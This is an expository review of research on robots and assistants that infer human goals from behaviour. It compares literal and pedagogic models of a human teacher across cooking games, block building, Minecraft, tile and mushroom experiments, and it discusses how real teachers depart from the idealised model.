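These games were very slow to solve because the original method treated each complete rule for the person, such as "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", as a separate option. With four recipes and four possible actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules, and combining them with four robot actions gives 1,024 options at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) realised in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most of these options are unnecessary. Once a program has a candidate plan for the robot, it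 can calculate the person's best action for each recipe directly, so it only has to compare the robot's four actions.

The result is still exact. For a game with two ingredients and three recipes, the computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

In one of the games Malik and colleagues solved, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. In the optimal solution, the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. She would have no reason to wait if she were working alone. Here she waits because both meals need bread, so preparing it wouldn't show the robot which one she wants, and the two of them can still prepare both portions on the next turn.

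Most of the benefit in their simulations came from the person's signals. When she signalled, robots that expected it made the right meal 96% to 100% of the time, but so did a literal robot that expected her to choose perfectly. A literal robot that expected her to make mistakes succeeded only 75% of the time. (If she cooked as though she were alone, no robot did better than 74%.)

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with a virtual "student" robot that expected to be taught and an "observer" that didn't, and knew which was which. Ten of the 12 preferred the student. The student was significantly more successful than the observer when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Each person did the five-recipe task only once with each robot, so this result comes from 24 meals.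 Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one said she tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people may signal even to a robot that doesn't expect it, although the task lasted only two turns and every participant knew the robot had to learn the recipe.

### A shape the person can't get

The cooking results show that a robot does better on average if it expects signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a literal robot can also make it impossible for a person to get what she wants. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

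The person moves first. If she wants A, the side is her only correct move. If she wants B, either move is correct, because the robot can make the other one. The side therefore fits both goals, like the pavement in the lawn example.

Let b be the robot's prior belief that she wants A. A literal robot that expects her to choose perfectly assumes that she will always choose the side for A, and half the time for B. After she puts a block at the side, it concludes:

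P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

As on the lawn, the belief never exceeds this limit, however rational the robot takes her to be. The limit is 50% if b is 1/3 and 33% if b is 20%.

The robot builds whichever shape it thinks is more likely. If b is below 1/3, a person who wants A will therefore get B wherever she puts her block. If she puts it at the side, the robot still thinks B is more likely and puts its own block on top. If she puts it on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and puts its own block at the side.

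### How the shared move becomes a signal

A robot that expects signals can avoid this problem. It models a person planning her move for a literal robot, and works out which move would suit her best for each shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that the modeled literal robot is also noisily rational, so it sometimes makes the wrong move.

Suppose b is 20% and the imagined robot has a temperature of 1. After a block at the side, it thinks A has a probability of 1/3, and it adds a second side block 34% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain that the shape is B, and it correctly chooses the side 88% of the time. The person can expect these points:

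| Her move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Both moves are equally good for building B, but only putting her block on top makes B clear to the robot. If she wants B, she should therefore put her block on top, so that the robot is more likely to finish the shape correctly. If she wants A, she should put it on the side.

The robot that expects signals uses these values to interpret her actual move. If her temperature is 0.1, she would choose the side about 1.2% of the time if she wanted B, and almost always if she wanted A. After seeing a block at the side, the robot concludes:

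P(A | side) ≈ (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.012) ≈ 95%

It therefore puts its own block at the side and completes A. As the person's temperature approaches zero, the robot's belief approaches 100% for any prior between 0 and 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning the person can correct its initial belief through her actions.

When b is below 1/3, the signal depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot never made any, it would build B whatever the person did. Both moves would then be equally good for her, whichever shape she wanted, and the real robot would learn nothing from her choice. If the imagined robot's temperature were 0.1 instead of 1, her two moves would differ by only 0.0025 points. Her own temperature would then have to be about 0.0006 instead of 0.1 to make the real robot 95% sure of A. A perfectly rational person would act on even that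 difference, but a real person probably wouldn't notice it. A designer who wants the signal to work therefore has to let the robot imagine a literal robot that makes mistakes fairly often.

### When signalling is free

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if the game meets two conditions:

1. Every goal has its own signal. The moves that are best for a person who signals one goal must not be best for any other goal.
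2. The signals cost nothing. After any of them, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The block-building game meets both conditions. The side signals A, the top signals B, and the pair can still earn the full two points after either move. The first condition means that a robot that expects signals learns the goal after one move, and the second means that this move loses the pair no points. No pair can earn more than one in which both players know the goal from the start, so this strategy is optimal.

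The game with staples and paperclips meets neither condition. Three actions are too few to signal every possible value of θ, and a person whose θ is 0.49 gives up 0.02 to signal. The first problem arises in any game with more goals than actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks both conditions before it returns a strategy. They leave to future work games in which several goals must share one action.

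Their evidence is proofs and simulations of the block-building game, without human participants, so it doesn't show that people who want B would put their block on top. Someone who wanted B but chose the side half the time would often get A instead. They argue, in reply to critics, that a robot that expects signals at least responds more to what people do.

Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, tested people in a related game where the helper has the hidden knowledge. A designer knows which key opens which door and leaves the keys on trays for a user who doesn't know. A literal designer would choose a tray that keeps the user's walk short. A pedagogic designer would also consider what the user will infer from the choice of tray.

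The 60 people who acted as designers made choices much closer to the pedagogic model's predictions (a correlation of 0.95) than to the literal model's (0.32). When two trays were equally convenient but only one made clear which door the key opened, they all chose that tray. The 50 people who acted as users knew that someone had designed the room to help them. In one room, the key was equally far from both doors. Users thought it more likely to open the second door, since a designer who meant the first could have used a tray closer to that door. Across all the rooms, though, the literal model predicted users' ratings nearly as well as the pedagogic one (0.91 compared with 0.95).

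As in Ho and colleagues' gridworlds, people chose between equally efficient actions based on what each action conveyed, but they also weighed clarity against convenience. When the clearer tray required a slightly longer walk, designers were divided between that tray and the closer one.

### What a Minecraft assistant assumes

Exact solutions are possible only for small games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger one, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft and the assistant has to work out the design from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The pair gains a point for each correct block it places or wrong block it removes, and loses a point for each mistake.

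Laidlaw and colleagues first choose a fixed model of the person and then train the assistant to work well with it, rather than calculating an equilibrium. In their formal definition, the person's actions depend only on the design and the current state of the building so, unlike the person in the cooking games, she doesn't adjust her actions to what the assistant believes. In practice, the models that predicted people best also used the history of the game, so they could capture some signalling if the data contained it.

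The data came from five people who built houses in 18 recorded sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped them without seeing the design. The researchers compared eight models of the person:

- Two models simply tried to build the house well, and one of these approximated the noisily rational formula. They predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people did.
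- Three models imitated the recorded actions. They predicted people well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated.
- Three models combined imitation with planning. They predicted people almost as well as pure imitation and built at about the same speed as people.

The assistants trained with the first two models performed worst. This is a problem for both literal and pedagogic models, which usually start from the noisily rational formula. For this task, recordings of a few people were a better guide to human behaviour.

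Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning. In simulation, their assistant reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or remove from 245 to 179. They then tested it with 16 people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. On average, the participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player and 4.0 for an expert human.

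Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues say the assistant can understand pragmatic communication, but this example doesn't require that ability. Removing a wrong block earns a point, so a literal person would also remove one, and a literal assistant could infer from the removal that the wall was too high.

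### Teachers and learners trained in pairs

Another approach is to train the teacher as well. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, did this with two simulated robot arms that arranged three coloured blocks. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show that blue and green belong together. If it moves blue to green, blue also ends up near red, so the goal is unclear. Moving green to blue avoids this.

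An ordinary teacher learned only to reach each of 35 goals. A pedagogic teacher also got a reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. In 500 test situations where one result could satisfy two goals, the ordinary teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and the pedagogic teacher 9%. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) reports a similar result for a simpler version of the task, where the goals involved picking coloured balls. The pedagogic teacher learned to avoid a pair of colours that satisfied two goals.

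The learner in the block task inferred the teacher's goal by asking which goal would make its own policy most likely to produce the same movements. Some learners also got a reward for recognising their own goals from their own movements. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call these learners pragmatic. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the four pairings performed as follows:

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached |
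|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Extra reward | 61% | 85% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 50% | 63% |
| Pedagogic | Extra reward | 69% | 89% |

Both changes helped, and the learner's extra reward helped more than the better teacher did. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the differences were much smaller, and all four pairs reached 93% to 97% of the goals.

The learners with the extra reward didn't expect teaching, so the second row doesn't show that a learner can safely expect it from a teacher who isn't trying to teach. As Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge, neither robot had a model of the other. The extra reward encouraged the learner to move differently for different goals, which made its policy a better guide to the teacher's movements. The learner drew no conclusions from what the teacher could have done instead, so it avoided the risk that a pedagogic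 learner takes with a literal human.

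## Literal and pedagogic robots on the same human data

A robot that expects a person to give signals helps more when she does, but it can do harm when she doesn't. Milli and Dragan studied whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. They first used a proof about games in which a human and a robot share a payoff, and then the paths that people took in the coloured-tile game.

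### Three steps to a ranking

Let H0 be the literal human, H1 the pedagogic human, R0 the literal robot and R1 the pedagogic robot. U(H, R) is the payoff that a human and a robot achieve together. It can be the reward they collect, as in an assistance game, or the accuracy of the robot's conclusions. The theorem ranks the four pairings:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each step of the proof uses one assumption:

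1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to the pedagogic human. No other robot can do better with her.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to the literal human.

The proof requires each robot to respond perfectly to the human it expects, but the pedagogic human can be irrational in any way that doesn't leave the pair worse off than before she started teaching.

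A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. In this sense, it is worse for a robot to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching than the reverse.

The lawn example shows how large the differences are. Suppose the payoff is minus the squared error in the robot's belief. If the grass is open and the robot gives that a probability of 1/3, the squared error is (1 − 1/3)² = 4/9. The table gives the average squared error when the grass is equally likely to be open or not, for a teacher who always crosses open grass and for one who crosses it three times in four. In each column, the pedagogic robot correctly assumes which kind of teacher it has.

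| Human and robot | Error, teacher always crosses | Error, teacher crosses 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.100 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.180 |

The error of 1/4 arises because the pedagogic robot is certain of the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases.

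Other ways of scoring the robots change the size of the gap between them but don't reverse their order. If only the best guess counts, the two robots tie, because both guess "off limits" after seeing the human take the pavement and "allowed" after seeing the human take the grass. If the score is the logarithm of the probability the robot gave to the truth, a pedagogic robot that expects the teacher who always crosses has an average score of minus infinity with a literal human, because it sometimes gives the truth a probability of 0.

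### When teaching is less clear than doing

The assumption in the second step isn't always true, even of a model teacher. Suppose someone wants either tea or coffee. She reaches for the right tin 98% of the time and for a tin of mixed sachets 2% of the time. A literal learner is certain which drink she wants after seeing her reach for the tea or coffee tin, but still gives each drink a 50% chance after seeing her reach for the mixed one.

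A teacher who uses pedagogical sampling with an exponent of 1 shows the mixed tin a third of the time, half as often as the right one. Her learner's average squared error is 0.083, compared with 0.005 for a learner who watches the literal person. Both kinds of learner draw the same conclusion from each tin, so the error depends only on the person's behaviour. A pedagogic learner watching the literal person therefore does better than a literal learner watching the teacher, which reverses the theorem's order.

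The problem disappears when the teacher's exponent is 6 or more, because she then shows the mixed tin less often than the literal person does. Milli and Dragan illustrate their theorem with proportional sampling, so researchers have to check for each task whether teaching helps a literal learner.

In practice it often does, as it did for observers of the tile game. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to demonstrate their goals clearly. These arms could infer their own goals from 95.6% of their demonstrations, compared with 83.4% for ordinary arms.

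### The designer chooses only the robot

The theorem's two mismatched pairs differ in both the human and the robot. A designer can choose only the robot, often without knowing which kind of person will use it. Milli and Dragan do not calculate which robot is better on average in this situation, but the answer follows from the four payoffs. If the person teaches with probability p, the pedagogic robot is better when:

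p × [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)] > (1 − p) × [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)]

The left side is the designer's gain from expecting teaching when the person teaches, and the right side is the loss from expecting it when the person doesn't. On the lawn, with a teacher who always crosses open grass, the condition is p/18 > (1 − p)/12, so the pedagogic robot is better only if p is above 0.6.

This break-even point depends on the details:

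- If the robot starts out 80% sure that the grass is open, p has to be above 0.75. If it starts out 20% sure, 0.53 is enough.
- With the milder teacher, who crosses three times in four, the break-even point falls to 0.55. Wrongly expecting her also costs much less, 0.013 instead of 0.083.
- Under the logarithmic score, the robot that expects the stricter teacher is never the better choice unless the designer is certain that the person teaches.

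The theorem therefore shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but not that it is better on average. The literal robot's worst case is U(H0, R0), which is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worst case, U(H0, R1). A designer who has no idea how likely people are to teach has a good reason to prefer the literal robot.

### Robots watching the tile players

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on paths that Ho and colleagues had collected from people. Some of these people were only playing for points, while others were also showing a partner which colours were safe. Each robot started by treating the eight possible reward functions as equally likely, watched a path and then picked the most likely function. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

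The pedagogic robot used the 2018 model of a teacher who plans for both the points and the observer's beliefs. The model's settings were the ones that had best matched these same players' paths, so the robot was relying on a strong cognitive model of them.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

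1. literal robot, people who were teaching
2. pedagogic robot, people who were teaching
3. literal robot, people who were just playing
4. pedagogic robot, people who were just playing

The difference between the top two pairs was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the pedagogic robot is worse with teachers. But there is no sign that it is better with them either, and without that advantage there is no break-even point. On these results, a designer would choose the literal robot whatever the value of p.

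Human observers of the same paths had fared better, since wrongly expecting teaching did not lower their accuracy on average.

The top two pairs contradict the first step of the ranking, which holds only if the robot responds as well as possible to the teachers it actually meets. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the model, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected, so the problem was that real teachers didn't behave like the model.

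### Teachers who were partly just playing

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were teaching only some of the time, or not at all, so they checked which model described each person better. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching.

They then simulated a group in which 70% of the people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

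In a second simulation, each person mixed the two models from move to move. A half-and-half mixture described the teaching group best overall, and with this mixture the pedagogic robot was still right 97% of the time. The best mixture varied a lot between individuals, however, and many were near one extreme or the other. When the simulation used each person's own mixture, accuracy fell to 90% again. Differences between people therefore reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than having everyone teach only part of the time.

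This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal robot, but with the real teachers it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot was less sensitive to these as well.

### A better prediction and a worse inference

Giving the pedagogic robot a better model of people did not make it more accurate. Milli and Dragan gave it a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, and such mixtures predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model did. Even a mixture with only 1% of the second model predicted them much better, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some moves that people make.

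They explain that predicting what people will do is a different task from inferring what they want. In their example, there are two reward functions and three possible actions. The data are nine observations:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen under reward function 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen under reward function 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities under reward function 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
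| Model 1's probabilities under reward function 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's probabilities under reward function 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To score a model's predictions, multiply the probabilities it gives to the nine observed actions:

Model 1: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033

Model 2: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008

Model 1 predicts the data four times as well as Model 2. The score for a model's inferences is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true reward functions, using Bayes' rule with even priors. Actions 1 and 3 identify the reward function with certainty under both models, so only the three cases of action 2 affect the score. After action 2, Model 1 gives each reward function a probability of 1/2, while Model 2 gives 1/3 to reward function 1 and 2/3 to reward function 2.

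Model 1: (1/2)³ = 0.125

Model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148

Model 2 therefore infers better although it predicts worse. (The published proof has a misprint in the last line, with an exponent of 3 instead of 2. That would give 0.099 and undo the result, but the correct figure supports it.)

The example depends on a prior that doesn't fit the data. Model 1's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. It does worse than Model 2 only because the learner starts with even odds, although six of the nine observations come from reward function 2. Model 2's error happens to compensate for this. If the prior were 1/3 and 2/3, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128.

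A wrong prior can't explain what happened with the tiles, because every player had played once with each of the eight reward functions, so even odds were correct. But prediction and inference can also come apart when the prior is right. By Bayes' rule:

P(behaviour | reward function) = P(reward function | behaviour) × P(behaviour) / P(reward function)

With a fixed prior, a model can predict well either because it infers well or because it captures what people do in general. Suppose a model correctly predicts that teachers often double back, but is wrong about which colours they are trying to point out when they do. It could predict their paths better than a literal model and still infer the wrong colours. Designers could choose the model with the best inferences instead of the best predictions, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute, because each inference involves all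 the candidate reward functions.

### How much error a wrong model causes

Later researchers are more optimistic about improving models of people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far an error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the error by the model's divergence from the person's behaviour. To calculate this, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability to the model's for each action, then average over the actions the person actually takes.

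In the worst case, a tiny divergence can produce a very large error in the reward. Their proof constructs a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to see, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they prove a reassuring limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

Here c measures how sharply behaviour singles out one reward function. The condition roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. This holds for many natural biases, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

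The researchers tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misled a learner that assumed near-perfect play. The learner's error fell as the researchers shifted its model from near-perfect play towards how these people really played.

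This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example. The upper limit on the error shrinks to zero as the model becomes perfect, but of two imperfect models, the one with the lower limit can still have the larger error. The Lunar Lander players were also not trying to teach, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a better model of teaching would help.

The same measure shows why the two mistakes on the lawn are so unequal. When the grass is open, a teacher who always crosses it diverges from the literal model by log 2, or about 0.69. A literal person diverges infinitely from the model of that teacher, because half the time she takes an action to which the model assigns zero probability. For the milder teacher, who crosses three times in four, the two divergences are 0.13 and 0.14. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from the robot's certainty about how a teacher would behave, and a designer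 can reduce it by having the robot expect a less reliable teacher.

The literal model can also be wrong about people, since it usually assumes noisily rational choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) examines learners that make this assumption about people with other biases. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't see a better one further away. The learner wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. In these simulations, using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases did when the learner knew about them. Milli and Dragan's ranking compares the literal robot only with the pedagogic one, so it does not show that either has a good model of people.

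### The reply from the block-building game

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot differently. They argue that it responds more to what the person does, even if its model is inaccurate, and that this gives her more control over the result. Their block-building game, where a block at the side fits both shapes and a block on top fits only shape B, is a good test of this argument.

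Suppose she wants A 20% of the time, the robot knows this, and she makes no mistakes. They don't calculate how often each robot would then build the wrong shape, but the rules of the game determine it:

| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 20% | 0% |
| Literal | 20% | 40% |

Because the person wants B in 80% of cases, the literal robot always builds B. The pedagogic robot takes a block at the side to mean A, but a literal person who wants B also puts her block there half the time. The pedagogic robot therefore wrongly builds A in 40% of all cases.

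The reply is therefore correct that the pedagogic robot is more responsive, but with a literal person it also responds to choices that mean nothing. The four figures fit the theorem's ranking, and the middle two tie because even a teacher can't change what the literal robot builds. A wrong shape loses two points whichever shape the person wanted, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice if the person is more likely than not to signal.

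That break-even point rises as she wants A less often. If she wants A only 10% of the time, the chance that she signals has to be above 78%. If she wants A more than a third of the time, the choice of robot doesn't matter, because both make the same moves.

Responsiveness is more valuable if the person can learn how the robot works. With the pedagogic robot, someone who notices that a block at the side always leads to A can get either shape every time. With the literal robot, she would never get A, even if she learned exactly how it works. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be better if people can teach them more easily, but in this game nobody can teach the literal robot, which is the simpler one.

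### Users who know the machine is listening

People who deliberately give a machine examples are more likely to act as teachers than people who are just doing a task. The pedagogic machine has done better than the literal one in experiments where real users give such examples. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) asked 48 online workers to get two robots to reproduce patterns on a seven-by-seven grid. The workers placed symbols, such as a red pig or a pebble, and after each one the robot guessed the whole pattern from 17,976 possibilities. The literal robot treated all patterns that fitted the symbols as equally likely. The pedagogic robot also took into account which symbols a helpful person would have chosen for each pattern.

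People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several explained that it could work out the size of a pattern from its corners, much as learners did in the rectangle game, while the literal robot needed pebbles around the outside to mark the pattern's edge. People were about as efficient with the pedagogic robot as the simulated teacher it expected, but less efficient than that teacher with the literal robot. Pu and colleagues conclude that people naturally assume a listener will take their intentions into account, and struggle when it doesn't.

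The task differs from the tile game in ways that favour the pedagogic robot. A symbol either fits a pattern or doesn't, so the robot doesn't need a model of how people plan a route. People also saw the robot's guess after every symbol and could correct a misunderstanding at once, whereas the tile players never saw what the robots concluded. People in the symbol task needed fewer symbols as the experiment went on, which suggests they were learning to communicate with the robots.

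The literal robot was also a weak baseline because it had no prior favoring simple patterns. In Pu and colleagues' tests with a simulated teacher, a robot with a handmade prior of this kind needed 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 3.34 for the pedagogic robot. Such a prior could therefore provide some of the same benefit without any assumption about teaching.

*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) reports a similar result for text-search patterns. Participants needed fewer examples with the pedagogic program and found it easier to communicate with. Being able to give negative examples helped them succeed with the literal program but not with the pedagogic one. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) also found, in simulations, that a pedagogic listener did better than a literal one when the speaker expected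 a pedagogic listener.

### Advice about mushrooms

A listener can misjudge how general a speaker's advice is meant to be, even when the speaker is clearly trying to help. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulates a guide who advises a mushroom forager. The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("spotted mushrooms are worth +1"). If the guide is thinking only about the patch in front of them, but the listener assumes she also has many later patches in mind, the listener generalises too far and does worse than a literal listener, which is the danger Milli and Dragan warned about.

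The same researchers then collected advice from real people. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues analysed 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, who knew whether each forager would visit one, two or four patches. They measured the average reward each kind of listener would earn in future patches:

| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pedagogic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 |
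| Pedagogic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pedagogic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |

A listener that inferred the number of patches from the advice did slightly better still, at 0.94. Every pedagogic listener did better than the literal one, including the two that often assumed the wrong number.

"Literal" means something different here than in the tile game, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The literal listener follows an instruction if the named mushroom is available and otherwise chooses at random. It never considers why the guide recommended that mushroom. The literal robot in the tile game does infer a reward function from what people do, so it is a much stronger competitor. The mushroom experiment also didn't test a pedagogic listener with a literal person, because everyone in it was trying to help.

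The advantage came entirely from instructions, where taking the guide's reasons into account raised the average reward by 0.42. For descriptions, doing so lowered the reward by 0.07. In the model, guides exaggerate when this would lead to better choices, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Real people almost always told the truth, so the pedagogic listener discounted statements that were literally true.

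## How real teachers depart from the ideal

Ho and colleagues asked people to teach with coloured tiles, but some seem to have just played for points. Even someone who means to teach may misjudge what the learner believes or take a shortcut in deciding what to show. A learner who expects an ideal teacher may then draw conclusions that are too strong, too weak or wrong, depending on how the teacher falls short.

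### Rules the teacher never thought of

Pedagogical sampling assumes that the teacher knows which hypotheses the learner is considering. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tested what happens when the teacher has to guess. They told 20 online workers how a machine worked: it came with five blocks, A to E, and lit up whenever B and E were both on top of it. Each worker then made at least three examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine. They made 8.2 examples on average and were confident that a learner would work out the rule (6.05 on a seven-point scale).

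Ten learners saw each teacher's examples and judged which of the 31 combinations of blocks would light up the machine. Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half were right 70.6% of the time, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign of partial learning because it is well above 50%. However, only the 8 combinations that include both B and E light up the machine, so someone who always answered "off" would have scored 74%.

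The learners also explained how they thought the machine worked. About half (104) gave the right rule, and 42 knew that it needed certain blocks but named the wrong ones. Another 45 described a different kind of rule, for example that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

The researchers tested whether the examples were poor by giving them to two simulated learners, a pedagogic one and a literal one that only checked which rules fitted the examples. The table shows how many of the 20 teachers made a simulated learner more than 95% sure of the right rule.

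| Rules the learner considers | Pedagogic learner | Literal learner |
|---|---|---|
| One block, or two joined by "and" or "or" | 15 | 13 |
| 120 rules, including mixtures such as "B, and either E or C" | 5 | 2 |

Expecting to be taught reduced the number of examples the pedagogic learner needed by only about one on average. The range of rules the learner considered mattered much more. Most teachers had given good examples for a learner who considered only simple rules, but too few for a learner who considered more rules.

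Expecting an ideal teacher becomes risky with rules about things like distance or spelling, which neither simulated learner considered. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that blocks B and E must touch and that their positions don't matter, and then sees the machine light up with the two touching. If the blocks would touch half the time when positions don't matter, then, as with the pavement on the lawn, a literal learner gives "must touch" a probability of 2/3, and a pedagogic learner who expects a teacher with an exponent of 1 gives it 4/5. But the teacher never thought of moving the blocks apart, so the pedagogic learner is too confident in "must touch", which is the wrong rule.

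In a second experiment, Aboody and colleagues kept the examples the same but changed which hypotheses the learners considered. Another 200 people first saw how two similar machines worked, both of which responded only to which blocks were on top. They then judged 92% of the combinations correctly, compared with about 85% in the first experiment, and 75% of them gave the right rule. Only seven proposed the wrong kind of rule, but 39 still named the wrong blocks, almost as many as before. The introduction therefore solved the problem of unexpected hypotheses but not that of too few examples. The researchers acknowledge that the online format may have kept teachers from making some kinds of example, so teachers with real blocks might do better.

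### Necklaces that read from left to right

A teacher may also follow conventions that the model leaves out. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach an apprentice what kinds of necklace would sell in 18 villages. Each village wanted three motifs, which were patterns of two or three beads. The teacher made one necklace per village from ten beads in two colours, and had to include all three motifs. Her bonus depended on how well other people learned from her necklaces.

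A village might want necklaces with the motifs 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. Ham and colleagues count 13 wrong sets of motifs that also fit the first necklace and 46 that fit the second, so pedagogical sampling favours the first. The first is also simpler, although the model has no built-in preference for simplicity.

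Pedagogical sampling described the teachers better than a model that picks any valid necklace at random, but the teachers' necklaces were even simpler than those from pedagogical sampling. On the researchers' measure of complexity, the teachers' necklaces scored 0.565 below random ones, compared with 0.243 below for pedagogical sampling. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, which places the three motifs one after another from the left and the spare beads at the end. Pedagogical sampling tended to produce 1000000101.

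The best-fitting model combined pedagogical sampling with a preference for this left-to-right order. A rule that only favoured simple necklaces fitted worse than pedagogical sampling, and the left-to-right preference alone fitted worse than the combination. Ham and colleagues suggest that teachers expect learners to read a necklace in order. Teachers may also have used this order because they typed their beads in sequence, and typing the motifs one after another is an easy way to make a valid necklace. The experiment did not measure effort, so it can't separate these explanations.

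The order was still useful. Another 295 people tried to work out the motifs from necklaces made by the teachers, the pedagogical model or the random model, without knowing the source. They identified the most motifs from the teachers' necklaces and the second most from the pedagogical model's. But when they made new necklaces, they did no better after seeing the pedagogical model's examples than after seeing random ones (p = 0.28).

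A learner that relies on standard pedagogical sampling ignores the order of the motifs, so it draws conclusions that are too weak when they are laid out from left to right. It may also be misled, because it expects a teacher of 00, 100 and 101 to make a different necklace from the one people tend to make. However, the task was hard for everyone. People identified about one motif in three on average, and in 30% of trials they named motifs that did not fit the necklace they saw.

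### Rules of thumb

To choose an example as the model does, a teacher has to work out what the learner will conclude from each possible example. According to *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, this reasoning can be highly effective but takes a lot of mental effort, and teachers can use simpler rules of thumb instead. Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, found that people use both strategies and adapt how they think about the learner to avoid effort.

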